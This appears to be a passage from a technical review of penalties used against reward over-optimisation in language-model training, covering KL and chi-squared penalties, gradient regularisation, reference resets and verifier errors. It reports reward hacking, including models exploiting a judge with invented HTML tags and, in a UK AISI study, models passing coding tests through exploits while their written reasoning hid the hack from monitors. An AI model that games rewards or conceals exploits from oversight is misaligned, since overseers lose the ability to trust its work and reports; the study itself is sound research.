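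Pessimism is easier to add to the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes fine-tuning a reward model so that it no longer overrates unfamiliar responses. Policies trained with the original reward model did much better with a KL penalty, while those trained with the pessimistic version did better without it. The method is practical and its results are encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on how far the policy can move from the people it is meant to imitate.

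## Penalties that replace or modify the KL term

The pessimistic imitator keeps the KL penalty and changes the reference policy. Other methods use an ordinary reference policy with a different penalty, for instance one that measures distance differently or applies to only some outputs. Each relies on an assumption about how the proxy reward goes wrong.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

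Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base their definition of a proxy reward on how designers choose one. Someone training self-driving cars to ease congestion might reward average speed, because in ordinary traffic higher speeds go with shorter journeys. The paper defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. A state is the situation the policy faces, such as the positions of the cars, and an action is what it does there. For other states and actions, the two rewards can differ by any amount.

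They define reward hacking as optimising a policy for the proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy. In their traffic simulator, the trained cars blocked the highway's on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the highway and raised the average speed but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely. The threshold is sensible, since the developers could have kept the reference policy, but it is lenient. A policy that has lost most of its earlier gains is over-optimised, yet it doesn't count as hacking until its true reward falls below the reference policy's.

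A high correlation does not make a proxy safe. In the earlier worked example with a good answer, a dull one and a hack, the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.99 because the reference policy produces the hack only once in a thousand responses. Maximising the proxy still replaces almost every good answer with the hack.

### A lower bound on true reward

The protection comes from limiting the chi-squared divergence, which squares each change in probability and divides it by the reference probability:

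χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y [π(y) − π_ref(y)]² / π_ref(y)

This equals the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the policy's own responses, minus 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. If ρ is the correlation under the reference policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the reference policy and measured in standard deviations of the respective reward under that policy.

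This follows from splitting the standardised proxy reward into ρ times the standardised true reward, plus a remainder. Under the reference policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy with a given χ² divergence from the reference can raise the remainder's mean by at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from true reward.

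Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and training has raised the proxy reward by one standard deviation. The square root of 1 − 0.8² is 0.6. If χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8, or −0.25, which does not guarantee any improvement. The bound falls to zero at a χ² of about 2.8. By the same inequality, a proxy gain of one standard deviation requires a χ² of at least 1, so the bound for that gain is at most 0.5.

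The theorem allows the errors to be systematic and to depend on the true reward, as long as the correlation holds on the reference policy's behaviour and both rewards have finite variance there. The trained policy must also avoid anything the reference policy never does. However, developers need to know the correlation to set the penalty, and to estimate it they need true-reward ratings for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. The bound can also be too loose to be useful. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task where some policy improves both rewards but the bound is zero or less for every policy.

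### Rare responses under a chi-squared penalty

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. With a penalty of β times χ², the factor grows only in a straight line:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · (r(y) − λ) / (2β), or zero where r(y) is below λ

The constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Applied to the worked example, where the proxy rewards are 1 for the good answer, 0 for the dull one and 2 for the hack, this gives:

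| β (chi-squared penalty) | Good answer | Dull answer | Hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.9% | 48.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 82.4% | 17.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.2% | 0% | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 94.7% | 0% | 5.3% |
| 0.001 | 49.8% | 0% | 50.2% |

The good answer's share peaks at 99.3%, compared with 85% under a KL penalty. The choice of β also matters less. Under the KL penalty, cutting β from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the hack's share from 8% to 99%, while under this penalty a tenfold cut from 0.1 to 0.01 raises it from 0.8% to 5.3%. Over-optimisation still happens if β is small enough.

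A chi-squared penalty improves on a KL penalty only when the hack is rare under the reference policy. A flaw that is already common there, such as padded answers, adds little to χ² as it spreads. Both penalties also treat responses with equal reward alike, multiplying their reference probabilities by the same factor, so chi-squared is no better than KL at separating correct answers from errors that receive the same reward.

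For heavy-tailed errors, χ² behaves much like the Rényi penalty that Zhang and colleagues tested, because the order-2 Rényi divergence is the logarithm of 1 + χ². In the earlier heavy-tailed example, χ² also grows as the policy shifts towards more extreme scores.

### Small changes in action, large changes in state

A chatbot's reply to a single prompt ends the task. In a longer task, each action affects the situations the policy faces later, so a policy can stay close to its reference in every action and still reach very different situations from those the reference would reach.

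Suppose a policy raises the chance of an irreversible mistake from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 at each step. The KL divergence at each step is only 0.0036 nats, but the probability of making the mistake within 1,000 steps rises from 1% to 63%.

Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy chooses insulin doses, the true reward measures the patient's health, and the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin. The trained policy usually gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy would have in the same situation. The shortfalls accumulated until typical glucose levels were far outside the healthy range.

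Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions a policy visits over a whole task, with later steps counting for less. In the diabetes simulator, this penalises the abnormal glucose levels themselves. They also prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a lower bound on true reward. The two kinds of penalty are identical for single replies to prompts, but they expect them to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

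Occupancy is harder to compute than action probabilities, because no formula gives the probability that a policy will reach a state. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish one policy's states and actions from the other's. They use its output to estimate the ratio between the policies' occupancies, and subtract a penalty based on this estimate from the reward. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the estimate is.

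### Results in five environments

Besides traffic and diabetes, the tests used a simulated pandemic, a language model and a small grid world. In the pandemic, the policy sets lockdown rules and the proxy leaves out their political cost. The language-model test follows Gao and colleagues in using a gold reward model. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered.

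The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, with higher numbers better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Diabetes (thousands) | Language model | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
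| KL on states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Penalising occupancy instead of actions made the clearest difference. On the pandemic and diabetes tasks, action penalties did not improve on the reference policy by more than the variation between seeds, while every occupancy penalty improved on it. When the occupancy penalty covered both states and actions, chi-squared beat KL in all four environments. When it covered states alone, KL had the better median on the traffic and pandemic tasks, although KL's traffic results varied very widely between seeds.

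For the language model, the chi-squared and KL penalties did about equally well, and both did far better than no penalty. Their medians differ by 0.13, while the standard deviation across seeds was 0.27 for KL and 0.07 for chi-squared. Five seeds are too few to establish such a small difference, though chi-squared may give more consistent results. Laidlaw and colleagues left out training on the "true" reward here because they found that a policy could hack it with enough optimisation.

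Each penalised result uses whichever coefficient gave the most true reward. Developers can't choose a coefficient this way because they don't have the true reward, so the table shows what each penalty can achieve when well tuned. Laidlaw and colleagues report that chi-squared and occupancy penalties also worked over a wider range of coefficients, which may matter more in practice than the best score.

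### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the same divergence to training directly on preference comparisons. DPO expresses a response's reward as β times the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y). Their method, χPO, replaces the logarithm with the ratio plus its logarithm and limits how large the resulting reward differences can get. This corresponds to penalising chi-squared and KL divergence together. (Their definition of χ² is half the one above.)

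The main concern is a response with too little data to estimate its reward reliably. Suppose a safe response has true reward 0.5 and the reference policy gives it half the time. Two rare responses each have a reference probability of 0.5%. One has true reward 1, and the other, like all remaining responses, has true reward 0. If neither rare response appears in the comparisons, the data can't distinguish them. Suppose training swaps their rewards. With β = 0.1, the optimal KL-penalised policy then gives the worthless response about 60% of the time, while the χPO policy gives it about 3% of the time and the safe response 93%. Even with the best β for each method, the KL-penalised policy gives the safe response only about 83% of the time, against 96% for χPO.

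Huang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The amount of data needed grows with the average ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) of the policy used for comparison. For DPO, it depends on the worst-covered policy that training could choose. The proof assumes that people's choices follow a true reward with random noise, and that the model can represent the optimal policy. It therefore deals with errors that come from having too few comparisons. If raters consistently prefer longer answers, that preference counts as part of the true reward.

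They compared χPO with DPO on Reddit summaries, using a 1-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the first row, which uses the usual DPO settings, the difference is within the margin of error. χPO tolerates bad settings much better than DPO, although its win rate still fell after four passes at the higher β. At the same β it also stayed closer to the reference policy, so part of the benefit comes from a stronger penalty. *SquareχPO* (2025) adapts the method to give robustness guarantees and differential privacy, which limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person's data.

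### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues don't measure distance from a reference policy at all. They look at how sharply the proxy reward changes around the current policy. If a slight rewording makes the score jump while the meaning stays the same, the jump is probably an error in the proxy. Their method therefore maximises

average proxy reward − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where ∇J is the gradient of the average proxy reward with respect to the model's parameters, ‖∇J‖ is its size, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This favours broad, flat regions of high reward over narrow peaks. To estimate the penalty's effect, the training code computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, and computes the gradient again. In one experiment this raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small beside the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

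The theory assumes that the true reward changes smoothly as responses change. If so, a steep change in the proxy must be a mistake, and the proxy is more accurate for a policy that produces fewer such changes. The proof covers policies that choose from a continuous range of actions with normally distributed noise, so it doesn't apply directly to text. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that a proxy can be wrong over a broad, flat region, which their method might even favour. A preference for longer answers could create such a region if the score rises gradually with each added sentence.

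They tested the method with Qwen 2.5 models on following instructions and on school mathematics. The instruction results are win rates against reference responses, and the mathematics results are accuracies on test problems:

| Task and source of reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
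| Instructions, reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, reward model | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, language model as judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, language model as judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Mathematics, answer key | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, answer key | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

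Gradient regularisation outperformed the KL penalty in every comparison. The largest gains came with the language-model judge, which policies trained without a penalty learned to exploit by adding superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. The size of the gradient rose as this hacking began, so it could serve as a warning sign. It would not reveal errors in flat regions.

On the instruction task, the model that judged the results had also supplied the preferences for the reward model, so the test can't detect the judge's biases. Ackermann and colleagues stopped all the runs on this task early, including those without a penalty, and the KL penalty still helped at every size, which suggests that it does more than early stopping. Gradient regularisation had its clearest advantage when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate reward model, resetting the reference policy did slightly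 better.

### Resetting the reference policy

As a policy improves, its divergence from a fixed reference grows, and the KL penalty can outweigh the reward. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report on long training runs for reasoning, describes a remedy in which the developers periodically replace the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained policy and restart the optimiser, which tracks past gradients.

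In theory this weakens the protection. With a fixed proxy reward, each stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so the best policy after k stages is the same as after training once with a penalty of β/k. In the worked example, β = 0.3 keeps the hack at 8% after one stage, but it would reach 72% after two stages and 99% after three.

In practice, resets have sometimes improved true reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained models on Reddit summaries and measured win rates with a gold reward model:

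| KL penalty | Pythia, 1 billion | Pythia, 2.8 billion | Qwen, 0.5 billion | Qwen, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reset at intervals | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

For the smaller Pythia model, they tried a range of fixed penalties and none matched the resets, so a weaker penalty alone doesn't explain the improvement. They think the extra training before each reset matters. In each stage, the gradient grew and then shrank once the reward levelled off. As the gradient shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses, so the next stage could start from a policy that the reward model scored more reliably. On the instruction task, however, resets did slightly worse than a fixed KL penalty for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and clearly worse for the 3-billion-parameter one (49.2% against 52.8%). Resets also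 made little difference to DPO.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give another reason why resets can help. In a problem they construct, the reference policy gives the best response at least one time in six, but ordinary reinforcement learning drives that response's probability almost to zero because shifting towards other responses first can raise the average reward. Training then stalls, and recovery can take exponentially many steps. A KL penalty to a fixed reference doesn't prevent this, since a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy is too weak to protect the best response. Resets allow a strong penalty at every stage, so the policy moves in small steps and the best response's probability doesn't collapse.

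This theory assumes the reward is correct. If the highest-scoring response is a hack, the same reasoning suggests that resets would help the policy find it.

### Penalising only suspicious outputs

GARDO, He and colleagues' method for image generators, combines resets with a KL penalty on only about a tenth of the images. For each image, the code calculates the share of other images in the batch that it beats on the proxy reward, then does the same with two other reward models and averages their results. The penalty applies only to the most suspicious images, those whose share on the proxy most exceeds this average. GARDO also gives extra credit to good images that differ from others made for the same prompt.

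The method assumes that reward models disagree where the proxy is wrong. It would not penalise an error that all of them share, such as overrating saturated colours.

He and colleagues trained an image model on two automatically scored tasks: writing legible text in an image and following prompts about the number, position and attributes of objects. They also measured image quality with HPSv3, a model of human preferences that played no part in the training:

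| Training | Text score | Quality after text training | Object score | Quality after object training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without the diversity credit | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| Full GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

Models trained with GARDO learned the tasks as well as models trained without a penalty, and lost much less image quality. The ordinary KL penalty still gave the best quality on both tasks, and after training on the object task, GARDO's images scored below the starting model's. Overall, GARDO makes a better compromise between learning and quality. Part of the benefit comes from the diversity credit, and the table doesn't separate the effects of selective penalties and resets.

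He et al. report four other measures of quality and one of diversity. Two of the quality measures are weaker evidence than HPSv3 because they come from the same reward models used to select which images to penalise.

Applying a KL penalty to every image can limit how much a model improves in training. He et al. trained models to draw between one and nine objects, then asked for ten. The starting model succeeded 1% of the time, and a model trained without a penalty succeeded 28% of the time. With an ordinary KL penalty, the success rate was 27% at β = 0.01 and 9% at β = 0.04. With GARDO, it was 38%.

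## KL penalties in training on automatically checked tasks

Most of the experiments so far used learned reward models, whose scores can rise a long way as the policy exploits them. A verifier usually gives only a few possible rewards. Many developers who train against verifiers have stopped using a KL penalty, mainly because it slows learning. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the penalty still affects which of the responses the verifier accepts a policy learns to give, and whether its written reasoning mentions a hack.

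### What a verifier changes

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a mathematics answer a reward of 1 if it matches the answer key and −1 otherwise. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a report on an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, uses a similar rule for function calls, which are requests that a model sends to other software. A call earns 1 if it has the right format and matches the correct call in every field, and 0 otherwise. The danger with rules like these is that wrong answers or calls that the checker accepts earn as much as correct ones. Heavy-tailed errors are not a danger, because no response can earn an extreme score.

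The KL penalty does little to stop a policy from passing. If a pass earns 1 more reward than a fail, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of passing by exp(1/β). At β = 0.02, that factor is about 5 × 10²¹, so the optimal policy passes almost every time on practically any prompt that the reference policy ever passes. Raising the pass rate from 2% to 100% can take as little as 3.9 nats of divergence.

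The penalty matters more for the choice among accepted responses, which the optimal policy keeps at their reference odds however small β is.

Some rewards combine several checks, which gives the policy more ways to score. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the reward for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, was the correctness score plus a tenth of the formatting score, so a wrong answer in the right format still earned some reward. Ackermann and colleagues used a reward of this kind for school mathematics, and without regularisation their smaller model concentrated on formatting at the expense of accuracy. The reward in *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics, multiplies the two scores instead, so good formatting earns nothing unless the answer is correct.

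A policy can also raise its average score by improving only on easier questions. In another experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics without regularisation. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest questions but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. With gradient regularisation, accuracy rose on both. The researchers describe the uneven result as a form of reward hacking, although the answers that earned the reward were correct.

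### Which recipes keep the penalty

GRPO originally included a KL penalty, but many later recipes remove it. Besides the reports above, the table covers *Bielik v3 Small* (2025), on a Polish language model; *MiMo* (2025), on a reasoning model from Xiaomi; and *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The entry for DeepSeek-R1 relies on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. The entries for GLM-5 and for TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, come from *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course.

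| Model or recipe | KL penalty towards a reference policy | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Kept | – |
| Bielik v3 Small | Kept, with β = 0.001 | Stable updates |
| DAPO | Dropped | Reasoning models can move far from their starting point, so the limit is unnecessary |
| MiMo | Dropped | The policy can learn more, and training stays stable |
| GLM-4.5 (reasoning) | Dropped | None |
| Olmo 3 | Dropped | Freer updates, with no over-optimisation or instability |
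| Aryabhata 2 | Dropped | Two models did not fit in the memory of two GPUs |
| GLM-5 | Dropped | Faster improvement |
| TMax | Dropped after testing | A small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward |

Most of these reasons concern learning speed, stability or computing cost. The DAPO team's argument gives good reason to expect a penalty to hold a reasoning model back, but it doesn't show that moving far from the reference policy is safe. The team's breakdown of results doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the penalty either, because it covers five other changes, which together raised a GRPO model's score on a mathematics competition from 30% to 50%.

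One of those changes also loosens the limit on each update. *DAPO* lets a token's probability rise by 28% before clipping takes effect, instead of the usual 20%, so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. In the earlier clipping example, the rare response could then approach certainty in 28 updates instead of 38.

*Olmo 3* is the only report in the table to claim that dropping the penalty did not cause over-optimisation. This is useful evidence from a large training run, but a rising verifier score alone could not establish the claim, because wrong answers that the verifier accepts also raise the score.

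Whether a KL penalty helps probably depends heavily on the quality of the verifier. In the school mathematics experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, the penalty improved accuracy when a language model judged the answers, but not when the answers were checked against an answer key. Good results without the penalty on tasks with exact answer keys therefore don't justify dropping it on tasks where the verifier is easier to fool.

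Lambert gives another reason why training without a penalty may be less risky than it sounds. He cites Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning tends to reach solutions closer to the starting policy than supervised fine-tuning, because the policy learns from its own responses. But a policy can still learn to hack the reward while staying fairly close to its reference.

Accounts conflict on whether the Chinese company Moonshot AI uses a KL penalty to train its Kimi models. Lambert reports that the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. Ackermann and colleagues cite a 2025 Kimi report as an example of keeping the penalty for stability. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) write in *Preliminary investigation* (June 2026) that both DeepSeek and Kimi use a KL-style penalty or an essentially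 equivalent per-token term.

These accounts may refer to different versions of Kimi, or to terms with different purposes. Like PPO's clipping, some recent methods limit how far the policy moves from the copy that generated the training responses, not from the original reference policy. Lambert says that developers of tool-using agents now worry more about movement from that copy. The agents' tasks can take dozens of turns, and the policy may change before a task finishes. The software that generates responses can also give slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. In TMax, instability increased after about 10 turns and was absent below five.

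The settings used by closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are mostly unknown. UK AISI notes that early published work included KL penalties but that the training details of current proprietary models are not public.

### Errors that many prompts share

On each prompt, the ideal penalised policy has the same ratio of accepted errors to correct answers as the reference policy. Li and colleagues built a task small enough to measure exactly how real training departs from this ideal. Its 64 prompts are multiplications of two numbers from 2 to 9, and the possible answers are the 100 two-digit strings from 00 to 99. The policy is a neural network with about 100,000 parameters. They could calculate the probability of every answer to every prompt throughout training, so their results don't depend on sampling.

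For each prompt, the verifier accepts the correct answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many prompts share the same wrong answer, from one to all 64, while keeping the total number of accepted errors fixed, so a simple error count can't distinguish the versions.

Before reinforcement learning, the model gave the correct answer 44.1% of the time. On an average prompt, 12.8% of the probability it gave to answers the checker accepted was on a wrong answer. The researchers call this share the hack fraction. After training without a KL penalty, the hack fraction fell to 2.5% and true accuracy reached 97.4% when each prompt had its own accepted wrong answer. When all the prompts shared one accepted wrong answer, the hack fraction averaged 16.0% and true accuracy was 84.0%.

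That last increase is weak evidence by itself. It depends heavily on one of the ten runs, which collapsed, and in the median run the hack fraction was slightly lower than before training. Other training settings gave much clearer increases:

| Training method | Change in hack fraction, separate errors (percentage points) | Change in hack fraction, one shared error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
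| Adam optimiser, step size chosen by verifier reward | −10.4 | +2.8 |
| Adam, step size 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| Adam, step size 0.01 | +21.0 | +86.9 |
| GRPO with sampled answers | −10.3 | +66.3 |
| Plain gradient descent | −7.7 | +86.7 |

A shared error does better than separate errors in every row, but the step size affects whether hacking increases overall. With plain gradient descent, the policy trained on the shared error ended up giving the same wrong answer on every prompt, and its accuracy fell to zero.

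The cause is that all the prompts use the same parameters. Training compares each response's reward with the average for its prompt. If the policy passes with probability V, an accepted response gets a credit of 1 − V and a rejected one gets −V. Suppose a fraction u of prompts accepts a certain wrong answer, the policy gives that answer equally often on every prompt, and learning on one prompt carries over equally to the rest. The average push on the wrong answer is then proportional to

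u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

When the pass rate is 50%, an error that the checker accepts on a tenth of the prompts gets a push of −0.4, while one it accepts on every prompt gets +0.5. As the pass rate rises, more errors get a negative push, so training can make an error more common early on and less common later.

This formula is only a rough guide. An error is reinforced more if the model already makes it mostly on prompts where it is accepted, and Li and colleagues found other effects about as large as the one in the formula. But they confirmed that sharing parameters matters. With a single network, each doubling of the number of prompts that shared an error raised the hack fraction by about two percentage points. When they gave each prompt its own copy of the network, hacking no longer depended on that number.

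A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference policy's mix of accepted answers, which could do harm in this experiment. With separate errors, a penalty of β = 0.3 cancelled the whole reduction in hacking and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. A policy that always passed the check but kept the reference policy's mix of accepted answers would be correct about 87% of the time. So about two-thirds of the lost accuracy came from keeping accepted errors that training would otherwise have removed, and the rest came from answers that still failed the check. The penalty should help where training would instead spread a shared error.

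Li and colleagues also compared two ways of repairing a verifier that wrongly accepted one error shared by all prompts and a separate error for each prompt. One repair removed the shared error and the other removed all 64 separate errors, so both ruled out the same number of wrong answers. With the step size chosen by verifier reward, accuracy after training was 98.7% with the first repair and 90.9% with the second. At a larger step size, the gap was 38 percentage points. The verifier's score stayed above 97% throughout, so it did not reveal the loss of accuracy. Developers with limited time should therefore first fix accepted errors that the model already makes on many prompts.

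The experiment may also explain why earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether reinforcement learning increases hacking. In one study that found no increase, the verifier's flaws were specific to each task. In another that found a large increase, a single hack worked on every task. Li and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis, since they have not tested it on those models. Their network is tiny, its answers have only two digits, and they taught it the errors the verifier accepts before reinforcement learning began. The experiment shows that sharing flaws across tasks can change how much a policy hacks, but the effect could be much larger or smaller in a large language model.

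### Hacks that the reasoning leaves out

The programming tasks in UK AISI's study resemble the shared-error case, because the same three exploits worked on every problem. The researchers selected problems that the models solved less than 2% of the time. They told the models about the weaknesses in the environment and asked them not to exploit those weaknesses. The models still earned the reward whenever their code passed the tests, whether or not it solved the problem.

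The researchers trained two open 32-billion-parameter models, Olmo 3 (three random seeds) and Qwen 2.5 (one seed), with and without a KL penalty. The models learned to hack in both conditions.

The penalty was probably too weak to prevent this. Its coefficient was 0.02, and a successful hack earned a reward of 4. Even if the reference policy had used an exploit only once in a million responses, using it every time would add 13.8 nats of KL divergence, for a penalty of 0.28.

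The penalty did affect the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before its final output. UK AISI calls this reasoning unfaithful when it doesn't match the output, as when a model describes an honest attempt and then submits code that uses an exploit. A language model checked for such mismatches. Olmo generally described its hacks when trained without a penalty, but its reasoning was less faithful with one in all three seeds. Qwen's reasoning was unfaithful about 70% of the time without a penalty and nearly 100% of the time with one.

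The KL penalty had these effects even though it made up only about 2–3% of the total loss. The Olmo result is fairly convincing because it appeared in every seed, but the single pair of Qwen runs adds much less evidence.

### KL as an implicit reward for reasoning

The proposed explanation is that a KL penalty on reasoning acts as a reward for reasoning like the reference policy. If z is the reasoning and y is the final output, the penalised reward is

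r(y) − β · log[π(z)/π_ref(z)] − β · log[π(y|z)/π_ref(y|z)]

The tests check only the output, so the reward r doesn't depend directly on the reasoning. The KL penalty does, and it favours reasoning the reference policy is likely to write. If the reference policy's reasoning usually describes solving problems honestly, the penalty discourages any mention of an exploit.

Suppose the policy begins every response with a remark about an exploit that the reference policy would make once in a thousand responses. This adds 6.9 nats to the KL divergence, which lowers the penalised reward by about 0.14 at β = 0.02. If the policy can use the exploit without mentioning it, it can avoid that penalty and still pass the tests. If it needs the written reasoning to work out the exploit, leaving the reasoning out would lose far more reward than it saves. The KL penalty should therefore discourage mentioning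 an exploit most strongly when the hack is simple.

The third term, the penalty on the output, could cancel this saving, because a hack may be very unlikely under the reference policy after honest-looking reasoning. Suppose the reference policy discusses an exploit in one in 1,000 responses and uses it in half of those, but uses it in only one in 10,000 responses after ordinary reasoning. Hacks that follow a discussion of the exploit are then five times as common as hacks that don't, and the ideal penalised policy would keep that ratio.

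However, UK AISI put the penalty in the loss rather than the reward. If that loss simply adds up a KL term for each token, it has the flaw that Tang and Munos identified, and would pull the reasoning towards the reference policy without taking into account how unlikely the code that follows is. This could be why the penalty favoured unexplained hacks, but testing it would require runs with the penalty in the reward.

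Some measurements support UK AISI's explanation. The reasoning contributed much less KL divergence when it was unfaithful than when it described the hack. When the researchers applied the penalty only to the final output, the rate of unfaithful reasoning fell to about half. But Olmo's reasoning was mostly faithful without a penalty, so pressure on the reasoning tokens can't be the whole cause. The researchers also consider whether the models had memorised the exploits and no longer needed to reason about them. They think this is unlikely to be the main cause, because Olmo learned the same exploits without a penalty and still described them.

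They also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward when a language-model judge rated the reasoning unfaithful. This made the reasoning almost completely faithful, but the models still hacked. The researchers are unsure whether this penalty is a safe solution, because a policy trained on the judge's ratings might learn to pass the judge's check without describing its reasoning accurately.

In separate tests of misalignment, models that described their hacks openly in their reasoning behaved badly about three times as often as models that hid them. UK AISI suggests that reasoning openly about a hack may lead a model to internalise the bad behaviour more deeply. If so, removing the KL penalty would make hacking easier to monitor but might also make models more likely to misbehave in other situations.

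The researchers doubt how far these results apply to commercial training. Nobody outside the major laboratories knows whether these laboratories use a KL penalty, and developers may have removed the easiest exploits from their training tasks. Leading models may also be better at describing what they do. However, when UK AISI tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini on tasks with known exploits, the models could almost always find the exploits without writing any reasoning first.

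Some companies say they keep their models' reasoning out of the reward so that it remains useful for monitoring. UK AISI argues they should also disclose any KL penalty on the reasoning, since the penalty can shape the reasoning even when no grader reads it.

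## Why the training record cannot reveal accepted errors

Because Li and colleagues had chosen the verifier's errors themselves, they could watch their policy's true accuracy fall. Most developers don't know which wrong answers their verifier accepts, though they have a detailed training record that includes every prompt, response and verdict. Moya and colleagues prove that this record alone can't guarantee that a developer will notice accepted errors, let alone remove them without losing correct answers.

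### Three teams with the same logs

Suppose three teams each train the same model to write a program that returns the middle value of a list. The verifier runs each program on a few lists, all with an odd number of items. A list with an even number of items has two middle values. For such a list, some of the model's programs return the average of the two and others return the lower one, but both kinds pass every test. Before training, 25% of the programs return the average, 25% return the lower value and 50% fail the tests. After training, 60% return the average, 30% return the lower value and 10% fail.

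The teams differ only in what they need. The first will use only lists with an odd number of items, so both kinds of program are correct for it. The second needs the average, and the third needs a value that appears in the list.

| Team | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either program will do | 90% | 90% | 0% | 0.42 |
| Needs the average | 90% | 60% | 30% | 0.42 |
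| Needs a value from the list | 90% | 30% | 60% | 0.42 |

If the teams also use the same random choices, their records are identical. The first two teams both see 90% of their programs accepted, and the second team cannot tell from its logs that a third of its accepted programs are wrong.

The general proof works in the same way. Let R(x, y) be 1 if the verifier accepts response y to prompt x, and let c(x, y) be 1 if the response is correct. Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier accepts every correct response, so R and c can differ only on accepted responses. Suppose two runs start from the same policy and differ only in c. If their records match up to some step, both policies give the same response, the verifier returns the same verdict and training makes the same update, so the records still match after that step. The record can include the policy's parameters, probabilities and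 gradients, because these depend only on the policy and the verdicts. If the random choices differ between runs, the two records still have the same probability distribution.

### Detecting, identifying and reducing errors

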